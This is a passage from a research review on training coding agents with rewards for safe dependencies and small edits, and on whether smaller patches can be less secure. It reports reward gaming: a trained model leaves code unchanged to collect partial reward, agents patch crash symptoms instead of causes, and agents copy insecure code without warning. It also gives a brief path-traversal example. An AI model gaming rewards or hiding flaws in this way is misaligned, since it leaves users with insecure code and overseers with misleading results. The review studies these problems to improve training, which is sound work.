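Models without tools choose vulnerable versions much more often. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models directly for Python code and asked them to state each library's version. Depending on the model, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks for which it gave versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2.46%, because they count tasks instead of individual dependencies and the models had to recall versions from memory.

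Agents declare fewer outdated package versions when they use tools that look up the latest release. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Neither model declared an outdated version for packages from npm or PyPI, the main Python registry, where they mostly used commands that fetch the latest release. Both declared outdated versions in all 30 of their runs for GitHub Actions, an automation service for which they wrote version numbers from memory. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, but it may lack security fixes.

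Fixing this problem probably doesn't require a new reward. Wang and colleagues found that asking models for safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable versions they chose. Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that checks each declared version against the package registry and blocks outdated ones. Agents then switched to the latest release in 93% of affected Opus runs and 96% of affected DeepSeek runs.

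A registry can't show whether the task needed the package in the first place. A reward would be more useful for teaching that judgment.

### Scoring dependency choices

Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would test this judgment along with the choice of version. It would have four types of task:

| Situation | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| The project already has a suitable package | Reuse it |
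| The task needs a capability the project lacks | Add an approved package |
| The standard library or existing code is enough | Add nothing |
| The task requires a version change | Choose a version with no known vulnerability |

Agents would attempt each task with and without a dependency policy in the prompt. The benchmark would penalise a new package only when the project or the standard library already offered a solution. In one proposed task, the agent has to check a digital signature. Adding an approved cryptography package would pass, while handwritten cryptography would count as unsafe. Penalising every new package would encourage agents to write their own cryptography, and could reward them for copying a package's code into the project.

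Singla and colleagues have published only the design. They also plan paired tasks that differ only in whether the project already contains a suitable package, which would help show whether an agent looks at the project before deciding.

Agents would also have to make different choices across attempts at the same task, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Their choices seem to vary more than enough. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each task and could compare the results for 183 combinations of task and language. It never declared the same set of packages all three times. In Python, the three attempts together declared an average of 5.5 different packages, and an average of only 0.2 appeared in all three.

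Combining dependencies with the rest of the attack surface in a single score is harder. In Andročec's experiment, the security paragraph removed about 6.6 findings per application and added about 3.3 direct dependencies. A score that added the two would show an improvement if each dependency counted as much as one finding, but a decline if it counted as much as three. Little evidence supports either weight, because a finding may be harmless and the risk from a dependency varies greatly between packages. An evaluation can avoid choosing a weight by reporting findings in the application's own code, declared and installed packages, and known vulnerabilities separately. But a reward has to combine these into one number for each attempt, or set limits on some and score only the rest.

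## Can a reward teach a model to make smaller changes without losing task success?

Researchers have used rewards to train small models to make much smaller edits when repairing single functions, and the share of tasks those models solve in one attempt has usually stayed level or risen. There is much less evidence from whole repositories.

### Rewarding correctness alone

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained two models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to repair functions in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They measured the edit cost of each repair, which is the number of lines it inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. When they used GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, the models solved more tasks as training went on, but edit cost also rose, eventually passing 0.6.

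Ke and colleagues call a repair precise if it passes the tests and its edit cost is no higher than that of the reference fix. On Verilog, this training raised the 7B model's share of correct attempts from 57.36% to 68.37%, but its share of precise attempts fell from 36.70% to 8.49%. On Python, the 3B model's share of correct attempts rose from 53.78% to 80.52%, but its share of precise attempts barely changed (33.72% to 34.27%), so almost all of the net gain came from repairs with a higher edit cost than the reference fix.

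The researchers think the models learned to rewrite code until something worked, without first locating the bug. In one of their examples, a function rounds a number written as text to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The buggy version handles cases such as empty text but has its two rounding directions swapped. A model trained with an edit penalty changed only the two faulty lines. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the whole function, which then rounded negative halves the wrong way and no longer handled empty text. Keeping existing code can therefore help correctness too, because that code often handles cases a rewrite would miss.

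### Four reward designs

Zhu and colleagues subtract the excess edit distance, *e*, from a small bonus for passing:

reward = 0.1 − *e* if the repair passes

reward = −0.2 if it fails

They count edit distance in tokens and divide it by the length of the longer version of the function, before subtracting the figure for the smallest known repair. Four attempts at the same bug might score as follows:

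| Attempt | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the smallest repair | 0 | 0.1 |
| Passes with a larger repair | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Fails | – | −0.2 |
| Passes with a very large repair | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Zhu and colleagues compare each reward with the group's mean, which is −0.125. The very large repair falls 0.175 below the mean and the failed one 0.075 below, so training discourages the large one more strongly even though it works. A working repair with an excess of 0.3 scores the same as a failed one, and one with a larger excess scores lower, as the researchers note.

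This may be acceptable when the smallest repair is a single line. It is riskier when a task has several reasonable solutions of different lengths, because a reward of this form could teach a model that failing is better than choosing the longer of two good solutions. In an audit of 100 unusually large working repairs by frontier models, an annotator judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes.

Ke and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the penalty small and applying it only to correct repairs:

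reward = 1 − *βP* if the repair is correct and the group is accurate enough

reward = 1 if the repair is correct but the group is not accurate enough

reward = 0 if the repair is incorrect

A group is accurate enough if the share of correct attempts reaches a threshold, *α*. To calculate *P* for a correct repair, the researchers subtract the mean edit cost of the group's correct repairs from that repair's edit cost and divide by the standard deviation of those repairs' costs. They pass the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

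The settings for the 7B model on Python were *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.05. With these, a correct repair of average size earns a reward of 0.975. A repair one standard deviation larger earns about 0.963, and one a standard deviation smaller earns about 0.987. Every correct repair earns more than 0.95, regardless of length, so it can't score below a failed one.

Such a small penalty can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all four attempts at a bug pass, two with short edits and two with long ones. GRPO converts their rewards of 0.987, 0.987, 0.963 and 0.963 into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. It would give the same advantages to two passing and two failing attempts, and any positive value of *β* would also produce them here.

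When one of eight attempts fails, that failure accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation in the group's rewards. The same difference in reward between a short and a long repair then changes the advantage by only about 0.07. The model therefore learns about size mainly from bugs it already fixes reliably.

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, multiply a score for size by a score for function:

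reward = size score × execution score

size score = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × *D*ₘ / *D*ₕ)

execution score = 0.2*b* + 0.4*p*ₒ + 0.4*p*ₙ

*D* is the product of (changed characters + 1) and (changed lines + 1). *D*ₘ is *D* for the model's edit, and *D*ₕ is *D* for the developer's edit in the original pull request. In the execution score, *b* is 1 if the code compiles, *p*ₒ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and *p*ₙ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

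A fully working edit of the same size as the developer's earns 1/1.33, or about 0.75. Because the execution and size scores are multiplied, a tiny edit that breaks everything earns nothing. But if a model returns the code unchanged, and that code still compiles and passes its old tests, the execution score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the size score is almost 1, for a reward of nearly 0.6. Even a fully working edit earns less than this if its *D* is more than about twice the developer's, which takes only about 40% more characters and 40% more lines.

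Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, put a limit on the penalty:

size penalty = −min(*η* × size of patch, cap)

They add a weighted version of this penalty to a score for whether the patch applies and how many tests it passes. They use the total to train a reward model, a second language model that predicts the quality of a patch, and then use its predictions to train the first model. Because the penalty is capped, a very long patch loses no more than a moderately long one. As long as the weighted cap is smaller than the score gap between passing and failing, a working patch keeps a higher target than a failing one. But the reward gives no incentive to shorten a patch if the shorter version would still be long enough to reach the cap.

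| Reward | What it compares the edit with | Can a working edit score below a failed one? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The smallest known repair | Yes, above an excess of 0.3 |
| Ke and colleagues | Other correct attempts at the same bug | No, if *β* is below 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | The developer's edit | Yes, for example below unchanged code that compiles |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing, as only the patch's own size counts | Only if the cap is set too high |

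Each way of judging a change's size has a practical limit. Researchers know the smallest repair only when they planted the bug themselves. A developer's edit is available for any task taken from a project's history, but it is only one of many possible solutions. Comparing attempts with each other needs no reference solution, but the least bloated attempt gets the best score even when all of them are bloated.

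### Results with planted bugs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 Python programs, each with between one and ten planted bugs. They tested it on the same types of bug and on 20 new types, such as swapping "min" and "max" or "break" and "continue". They compared reinforcement learning with three other methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to copy the known smallest repairs.
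- **Rejection sampling** trains it to copy the smallest of its own passing repairs.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.

They also measured the change in each model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench change, points |
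|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best on familiar bugs but did far worse on new ones, which suggests that the model mainly learned to reverse particular kinds of damage. This method's very low excess on new bugs is misleading because it covers only repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning solved about as many new bugs as rejection sampling and DPO, with roughly half their excess. It was also the only method that didn't lower the general programming score.

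Supervised training doesn't always fail in this way. *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B model to merge a given snippet into a file without changing anything else. The supervised version was correct on 94.4% of tasks, compared with 93.8% for a version trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for every line changed outside the target region. On files too long for ordinary prompts, the gap was wider, at 84.3% against 64.7%, though there were only 51 of these tasks. Imitation may have been enough because merging a snippet requires careful copying but no diagnosis.

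For a reward designer, the more important comparison is between training with and without the size penalty. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded correctness alone, Pass@1 on new bugs was 0.735 and the average excess was 0.189. With the penalty, Pass@1 was 0.782 and the excess was 0.050. The gain in Pass@1 is 19 of 400 tasks, so some of it could be chance, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced task success.

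In a separate experiment with exactly one bug per program, training with the penalty cut the excess from 0.089 in the untrained model to 0.024, while Pass@1 went from 0.745 to 0.753. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, excess also fell steadily during training while Pass@1 held or improved.

The model seems to have acquired a preference more than a new skill. Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With a moderately large set of added weights, the excess was 0.051 and Pass@1 was 0.797. A developer could in principle switch the added weights off for tasks that call for a large rewrite.

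The effect also held for real bugs in another language. The researchers tested the models on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, using only those that developers had fixed within one method.

| Model | Pass rate | Excess | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 7.4% | 0.114 | 51.9 |
| 4B, after training | 7.0% | 0.060 | 35.3 |
| 14B, before training | 14.9% | 0.105 | 40.3 |
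| 14B, after training | 14.5% | 0.074 | 34.5 |

Pass rates hardly moved, but they were so low that this is weak evidence about whether a size penalty would interfere with difficult repairs. A model that solves 7% of the bugs is probably solving the easiest ones, where a small edit is most likely to be enough.

### One attempt and ten attempts

Ke and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary GRPO using the same data and settings. Besides Pass@1, they report Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts. In the table, the first number in each pair is for correctness alone and the second is for the edit penalty.

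| Model and language | Pass@1, % | Pass@10, % | Precise attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.52 / 79.05 | 88.43 / 81.09 | 34.27 / 67.96 |
| 7B, Python | 89.82 / 91.19 | 91.93 / 93.22 | 47.44 / 81.62 |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.90 / 52.64 | 65.44 / 69.93 | 18.55 / 37.40 |
| 7B, Verilog | 68.37 / 68.66 | 72.89 / 72.75 | 8.49 / 68.11 |

The penalty greatly increased the share of precise repairs in every case, and Pass@1 fell only for the 3B model on Python, by about 1.5 percentage points. With the penalty, nearly all of the 7B model's correct Verilog repairs were also precise. This result may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the Verilog training and test programs come from the same collection and language models planted the bugs in both.

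The main drawback of the penalty was a lower pass@10 for the 3B model on Python. It was 7.34 points lower than without the penalty, and also lower than the 86.48% the model scored before any training. Pass@10 was only about 2 points higher than pass@1, which suggests that the model had started to produce much the same repair every time. This loss isn't visible in pass@1, but it would affect anyone who runs an agent several times and keeps the version that passes. Less varied attempts could also slow further training.

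This happened in one of four cases, and the 3B model on Verilog did better on both measures with the penalty. Rewarding small edits therefore does not always cause the loss, but researchers who test such rewards should report success over several attempts as well as over one.

Ke and colleagues also varied the accuracy threshold and the strength of the penalty for the 7B model on Python.

| Threshold *α* | Strength *β* | Pass@1, % | Precise attempts, % |
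|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 89.82 | 47.44 |
| 0 (penalty always on) | 0.05 | 90.73 | 81.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19 | 81.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78 | 77.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06 | 80.27 |

The researchers designed the threshold to protect correctness, but it made almost no difference when the penalty was weak. Pass@1 differs by less than half a percentage point between the second and third rows, on a test of 164 tasks. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 did more harm, lowering both Pass@1 and the share of precise repairs. On this evidence, keeping the penalty small matters more than choosing when it starts.

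Smaller edits also made the models faster. Some systems speed up code editing by using the original program as a draft and checking many of its tokens at once. This works best when most of the program stays the same. On Verilog, the 7B model produced 24.34 tokens a second before training, 28.15 after training with the edit penalty and 15.87 after training on correctness alone.

### Edits from real pull requests

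Zhong and colleagues studied a setting closer to everyday development. They took changes to individual functions from merged pull requests in Rust projects, had several models write their own versions of the original functions, and asked a model to apply each change. Four open-weight models generally edited other models' code more than their own, so the researchers trained Olmo3 7B on functions that a different model had written, using only 355 training tasks.

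Edit size in the table runs from 0 (the smallest edit that any of seven models and variants made on a task) to 1 (the largest). Each pair lists the untrained Olmo3 7B first and the trained one second.

| Author of the original function | Edit size | Passes all tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 / 0.20 | 16.92 / 19.07 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 / 0.22 | 16.23 / 18.42 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 / 0.24 | 20.00 / 25.33 |
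| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 / 0.15 | 12.36 / 20.85 |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 0.47 / 0.21 | 24.05 / 20.25 |

Edit size more than halved in every row, and success rose in all but the last. That row covers only 79 tasks, and success dropped by three. The size score may not have contributed to the rise in success, because Zhong and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one and with a stricter prompt, but not with a model trained on the execution score alone.

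Some of the reduction in size also came from edits that failed or were never made. On tasks that both versions of the model solved, edit size fell less, for example from 0.31 to 0.22 on Qwen's functions and from 0.35 to 0.22 on GPT-OSS's. The trained model returned the function unchanged on 19.94% of all tasks. The researchers believe it learned to leave code alone when it didn't know how to complete a request. The reward of nearly 0.6 for doing nothing would encourage this.

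In their examples, restraint sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. One task was to add a case for a new type of processor. The trained model added only that case, while the untrained model also invented a data type with invalid syntax, and its code didn't compile. Another task was to replace an old error type with a new one throughout a function. The untrained model did so, but the trained model kept the old type and made an unrelated change. A missed replacement usually causes an obvious error, but a model that learned to skip small, necessary security checks in the same way could do damage that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal.

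### Adding complexity to the reward

Zhu and colleagues added a cognitive complexity term to the reward to encourage simpler code, but it made the results worse.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.735 | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 0.770 | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 0.782 | 0.050 | 0.185 |

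The model trained with the complexity term added more complexity than the one trained on correctness alone. The reward that penalised edit size, with no complexity term, produced the simplest repairs.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that cognitive complexity is too coarse a measure for repairs this small. Changing "<" to "<=" fixes many bugs without changing the complexity score, but many unnecessary edits, such as renaming a variable, don't change it either. When the score does change, it moves by at least one point, whereas edit distance varies by hundredths. The complexity term therefore does not capture most differences between attempts and may outweigh edit distance in the rest.

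That would explain why the term didn't help, but not why complexity rose above its level when the reward was for correctness alone. The averages cover only passing repairs, so a few very convoluted ones could account for part of the increase. The safest conclusion is that the term didn't help in this experiment, not that penalising complexity generally makes code more complex. Complexity was also a poorer guide to which repair developers found easier to review. It matched their majority view in 72.7% of decided cases, well below the figure for excess edit distance.

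Complexity measures may work better as feedback than as a reward. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) inserted a short message into an agent's context after each turn that changed code, naming any changed function whose cyclomatic complexity exceeded a limit. Across three benchmarks of long tasks and four strong models, this significantly reduced the concentration of complexity in a few places and did not affect correctness on held-out tests. The agent could decide whether each named function was worth simplifying, and nobody had to weigh complexity against correctness in a single number. The tasks were also much larger than one-line repairs, so a complexity score had more code to measure.

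### Asking for small edits

Training is expensive, so training with a reward should work better than prompting the model to make a small edit. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 configurations of frontier models with and without a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The request lowered average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, reduced added complexity by 26.6% and raised Pass@1 by 2.3 percentage points. The models that over-edited most improved most. Excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, but changed little for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

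Stricter wording had a larger effect. Qwen3-14B had an average excess of 0.123 when asked only to fix the function, 0.035 when asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 when given a budget of three lines. Pass@1 was 0.790, 0.808 and 0.793 respectively. With the stricter prompts, its edits were about as small as those of the trained 4B model, although the test sets differ. A three-line budget suits these tasks particularly well because no reference repair touches more than two lines, but it would make most feature requests impossible.

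Other experiments found prompting less dependable:

- **GPT-4 on Verilog.** Ke and colleagues asked for minimal changes, and precise repairs rose from 2.30% to 22.13%, but Pass@1 fell from 69.52% to 55.99%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, both figures rose.
- **Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on Python.** The same request raised precise repairs from 60.67% to 66.52%, far short of the 81.62% that training with the edit penalty achieved.
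- **Olmo3 7B on Rust.** Zhong and colleagues used a detailed prompt listing what to leave alone. Edits became slightly smaller on three authors' functions and larger on the other two. The share of edits that passed every test rose for three authors and fell for two.

The models in these three cases are much weaker than current frontier models, which may follow such instructions better. But such instructions seemed to make little difference in the repository repair systems that Luo and colleagues compared. None of these studies compared a frontier model trained with a size penalty to the same model given a good prompt. Until someone does, a prompt is the sensible first choice for a strong model, and the case for training is clearest for small models.

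### From functions to repositories

The functions in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues average about ten lines. Those in the Rust study have 20 to 200 lines, but the model receives the rest of the pull request and has to edit only one function. In repository work, an agent has to find the relevant files, may need to change several of them, and often writes tests. Applying a size penalty to repository work raises three problems.

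A penalty on the size of the whole patch would also count useful additions, so it would discourage the tests that Goel and colleagues found agents writing. The studies above didn't face this problem because their functions contain no tests.

**The right size for a change is hard to know.** A new feature may need hundreds of lines, and two good designs can differ greatly in length. The correlation on DeepSWE between success and unneeded code is another, weaker reason for caution.

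**The penalty applies most often to strong agents.** An agent that solves most tasks produces many groups in which only size affects the advantage, so even a weak penalty could drive much of the training. A designer could limit this by not dividing by the standard deviation or by ignoring small size differences.

Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on repository tasks with a capped size penalty, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved rose from 17.8% to 40.7%. Such a penalty is therefore at least compatible with a large improvement. But the method also included supervised training on a stronger model's solutions and a system for assigning credit to individual lines. The ablations vary those other parts, so the effect of the size penalty is unknown. The reward model's input also includes only the patch, not the bug report, so its score can't reflect whether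 a long patch was appropriate for the task. And the trained model writes a patch in a single step, while a coding agent takes many.

Another approach is to have a language model judge whether a change is too large. *Orchard* (2026) describes training for repository tasks in which a judge scores each run against a rubric. One item, with 15% of the weight, covers whether the patch is minimal, addresses the root cause and stays within files the agent has read. Scores for this item rose during training, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that patches became shorter, because the item combines three qualities and the same judge supplied both the scores and the reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a similar rubric for successful runs, covering whether edits were targeted and whether the agent avoided overly broad or risky changes. Unlike a line count, a judge can allow for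 a task that needs a large patch, but its scores are harder to check.

A cautious first experiment on repositories could combine the features that worked best on functions. It would count only changes to the program's own code, not to tests or documentation, and compare each passing patch with other passing patches for the same task. The penalty would be small enough that a working patch always scored above a failed one. Researchers could measure necessity precision as well as patch size, to check whether the agent had stopped writing unneeded code or had just compressed the code it needed. They would also need to count the tasks on which the agent changed too little, since the Rust results suggest that this is the most likely way for a size penalty to fail.

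## Can a smaller change be less secure?

A smaller change can be less secure if it leaves out input checks, access controls or error handling. Programs often depend on such code even though it does nothing in normal use. Ordinary tests mostly supply normal input, so a patch without this code can still pass them, and it is usually shorter. A reward that combines such tests with a size penalty would then favour the less secure patch.

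Nobody appears to have tested whether training agents to make smaller changes makes their code less secure. The experiments on size rewards measured correctness and edit size, but not whether the resulting programs could withstand attacks. The available evidence comes from related problems.

### A download fix with a missing check

Suppose a web service lets users download reports from a folder, but fails when a file name contains a space. Web addresses encode spaces, so "annual report.pdf" arrives as "annual%20report.pdf", and the service looks for a file with literally that name. The code has two lines:

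```
path = folder / name
return send(path)
```

The smallest fix decodes the name and changes one line:

```
path = folder / decode(name)
return send(path)
```

A longer fix also checks that the file is inside the folder:

```
path = (folder / decode(name)).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
    return not_found()
return send(path)
```

A test that downloads "annual report.pdf" passes with either fix. But decoding also turns "%2F" into a slash, so with the one-line fix, an attacker who requests "..%2Fpasswords.txt" receives a file from outside the reports folder. If the web framework already blocks names with a plain slash, the original code was safe and the one-line fix introduced the vulnerability.

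Suppose an agent makes four attempts at this bug and produces each fix twice. Under Ke and colleagues' reward, the short patches would have an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1, so training would teach the agent to leave out the check. Adding a test that requests "..%2Fpasswords.txt" would reverse the advantages, because the short patches would fail it.

The test has to use the right form of the attack. A request for "../passwords.txt" would never reach this function, so both fixes would pass. Sun and colleagues tested web applications for this type of flaw with plain, encoded and double-encoded names, among others. They counted an attack as successful only if the application read a planted file or wrote outside its intended folder.

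### Deleting code that no test exercises

The closest tested equivalent of a strong size penalty is debloating, in which a tool shrinks a program by removing features its users don't need. Some debloating tools take example inputs and delete code the program doesn't need to handle them. Yuan, Leng and colleagues, in *Studying and Improving the Soundness of Input-Based Feature-Oriented Debloating*, applied seven such tools to 18 programs, most of them command-line utilities. They then fuzzed the debloated programs, looking for crashes that the originals didn't have.

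The six tools with usable results each removed, on average, between 37% and 71% of a program's code and introduced between 49 and 93 new crash bugs. About half of these bugs affected features that the tools were supposed to keep. A major cause was that the tools deleted checks for invalid input, along with assignments and return statements that the example inputs didn't seem to need. The developers of one tool, Chisel, say it avoids introducing new errors or vulnerabilities, but Yuan and colleagues found that it introduced an average of 86 new crash bugs per program.

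Removing more code didn't always cause more bugs. One tool removed 68% of the code and introduced 70 bugs, while another removed 55% and introduced 93. These tools are also only loosely comparable to agents, because they delete code from a finished program without considering its purpose, while an agent can recognise a security check and keep it. Still, the study shows that a program can pass every required test after losing much of its protection.

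Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, found a related problem with gadget counts, which debloating researchers often use as evidence of a smaller attack surface. Gadgets are short sequences of instructions already in a program that an attacker can chain together to do harm. Deleting source code changes how the compiler arranges the rest, which can create new gadgets. In one function of the libcurl library, deleting eight lines removed one gadget and created two. The total for a whole program usually falls, but an attacker needs only a few suitable gadgets, so the smaller set can be more useful than the original.

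### Copying flaws from neighbouring code

Agents can also keep changes small by following the patterns a project already uses, which is safe only if those patterns are secure. Sun and colleagues used two sets of tasks to test whether agents copy flaws from existing code.

In the first set, agents wrote a new web application in a repository that already contained up to five others. The 96 tasks covered 24 application designs in each of four programming frameworks. The new application didn't depend on the existing ones, which came in secure and insecure versions. The researchers ran functional tests and attacks on each result.

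The second set contained 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, including the video tool FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to rewrite it. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer triggered it.

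GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted both sets, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted only the second. For web applications, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The effect was much larger in the C and C++ projects, where the success rate averaged 35.4 points lower with insecure surroundings than with secure ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

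Instructions changed the size of this gap but never closed it:

| Instruction, C and C++ tasks | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings, points |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 |
| Avoid copying bugs, or follow security best practice | 11 to 32 |

The 35.4-point gap is probably larger than it would be in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks with a known risk and closely related code nearby. The C and C++ tasks also had no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

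The agents could often find the flaws in their own code, succeeding 69.9% of the time. When Sun and colleagues instead asked three of them to explain their vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents attributed it to following a similarly flawed part of the project in 76.5% of cases. But the agents rarely gave a warning unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five models never did.

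The study didn't ask for small changes or reward agents for making them. An agent can follow existing code without writing less, for example by copying a long insecure function. But when the existing code lacks a check, following it also means writing less. In one task from the smart card project OpenSC, GPT-5.6 Sol included a bounds check when a similar function had one and omitted it when the function didn't. A size penalty would probably have strengthened the tendency to omit the check. In a project with good security, however, a size penalty could encourage an agent to reuse existing protections, which would have prevented the unsafe Django rewrite that Sajadi and colleagues found.

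A project's written instructions might have a similar influence. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) raises the possibility that a file that recommends removing defensive checks as a convention could lead agents to write code that works but is vulnerable.

### Fixing the crash instead of the cause

An agent repairing a known vulnerability may stop the reported crash without correcting the mistake behind it. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. A wrong condition in the compiler left some function arguments unpacked, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them as an array. The developers corrected the condition. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation still crashed and some other inputs silently gave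 wrong results.

The PatchBench benchmark contains 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In each task, the correct fix lies outside every function listed in the crash report. The researchers moved the vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altered the surrounding code so that agents couldn't simply recall the original fix.

Agents received the project, an error report and one input that caused the crash. The researchers then used fuzzing to generate other inputs that triggered the same vulnerability, as well as harmless inputs. A valid patch had to stop all the crashes, produce the same output as a reference fix on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

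| Agent | Stops the original crash, % | Stops related crashes too, % | Passes every check, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 45.3 |

Many of the failures came from patching the symptom. Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another part of the evaluation, and 41 of them added an incomplete check near the crash site. The proportion was similar for the other two agents in the table. Some other patches rejected valid input or deleted the feature that crashed. Spending more on each task barely helped. Codex reached 61.5% when its budget rose from $5 to $15, and did not improve further at $25.

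These results show that passing one security test is weak evidence of a good fix, but they don't show that short patches are worse. In the mruby case, the correct fix changed an existing condition while the bad one added code, so a size penalty might have favoured the correct fix. But a penalty that counted only added lines would favour deleting a feature over almost any real repair.

### Uninstalling the security software

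Reducing a system's attack surface can make it less secure, just as choosing a smaller change can. Nayak, Marino and colleagues pointed out in *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (2014) that adding security mechanisms to an operating system may enlarge its attack surface while making it more secure. Pendleton and colleagues later gave the reverse example, in which uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface but makes the system less secure.

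With Howard's weights, removing a virus scanner that runs by default with administrator rights lowers the quotient by 2.1. The reduction reflects a real risk, because a scanner opens files from strangers and a flaw in it could give an attacker extensive access. But the quotient doesn't count the attacks the scanner blocks. A coding agent trained on such a score might remove a component that scans uploaded files if no test covered it.

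Neither group tested the objection directly, but Nayak and colleagues analysed attack reports from 6.3 million computers over four years, and their results give some support to both sides. The share of known vulnerabilities that attackers exploited fell notably with Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10, which both added a sandbox (code that limits what a compromised program can do). However, *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* (Dumitraș, 2014) notes that Internet Explorer 7 also dropped support for several old features to reduce its attack surface. The effects of adding the sandbox and removing the features can't be separated in this data.

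Of the ten most attacked Windows vulnerabilities, six were in components that users could switch off. The vulnerability that the Conficker worm exploited accounted for about 99% of the attacks on these ten, and users couldn't switch off the component that contained it. Switching off the optional components could have prevented 67.3% of the other attacks. Removing unneeded features is useful, but some of the most exposed code has to stay and needs protection.

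### The case for keeping a size penalty

Added defensive code doesn't always make a program safer. The input checks that GPT-5.4 added to a function with a one-line bug had nothing to do with the bug, and about half of Codex's failed PatchBench patches contained a check in the wrong place. Some checks do harm by rejecting valid input. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that giving agents extra guidance about security risks made their solutions work less often. But in the study by Sun and colleagues, a general security reminder substantially raised the share of web applications that were both correct and secure. It is also hard to identify useless checks from the tests alone, because most of the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found changes what a program does.

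Another argument for a size penalty is that people can review small patches more easily. There is good evidence that small patches take less effort to review. It is less clear that reviewers would catch more vulnerabilities in agents' patches if those patches were shorter, particularly when the flaw is a missing check.

The best reply is that the size penalty can be limited to patches that have already passed security tests. In the download example, this would be enough to protect the check. Yuan and colleagues partly tested this idea in the debloating study. They compared a tool that kept only the code its example inputs used with a version that also had to handle crash-causing inputs found by fuzzing. The average number of new bugs fell from 93 to 53, so the extra tests helped a good deal but left most of the bugs. The tool still removed 50% of the code, compared with 55% before.

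Yuan and colleagues eliminated more than 98% of the bugs by replacing each deleted branch with a short instruction to stop the program. This made the programs only about 6% larger, but also slightly worse at handling new inputs for the features they were meant to keep. A few lines that reject unexpected input can therefore provide much of the protection of the code they replace, at least against crashes.

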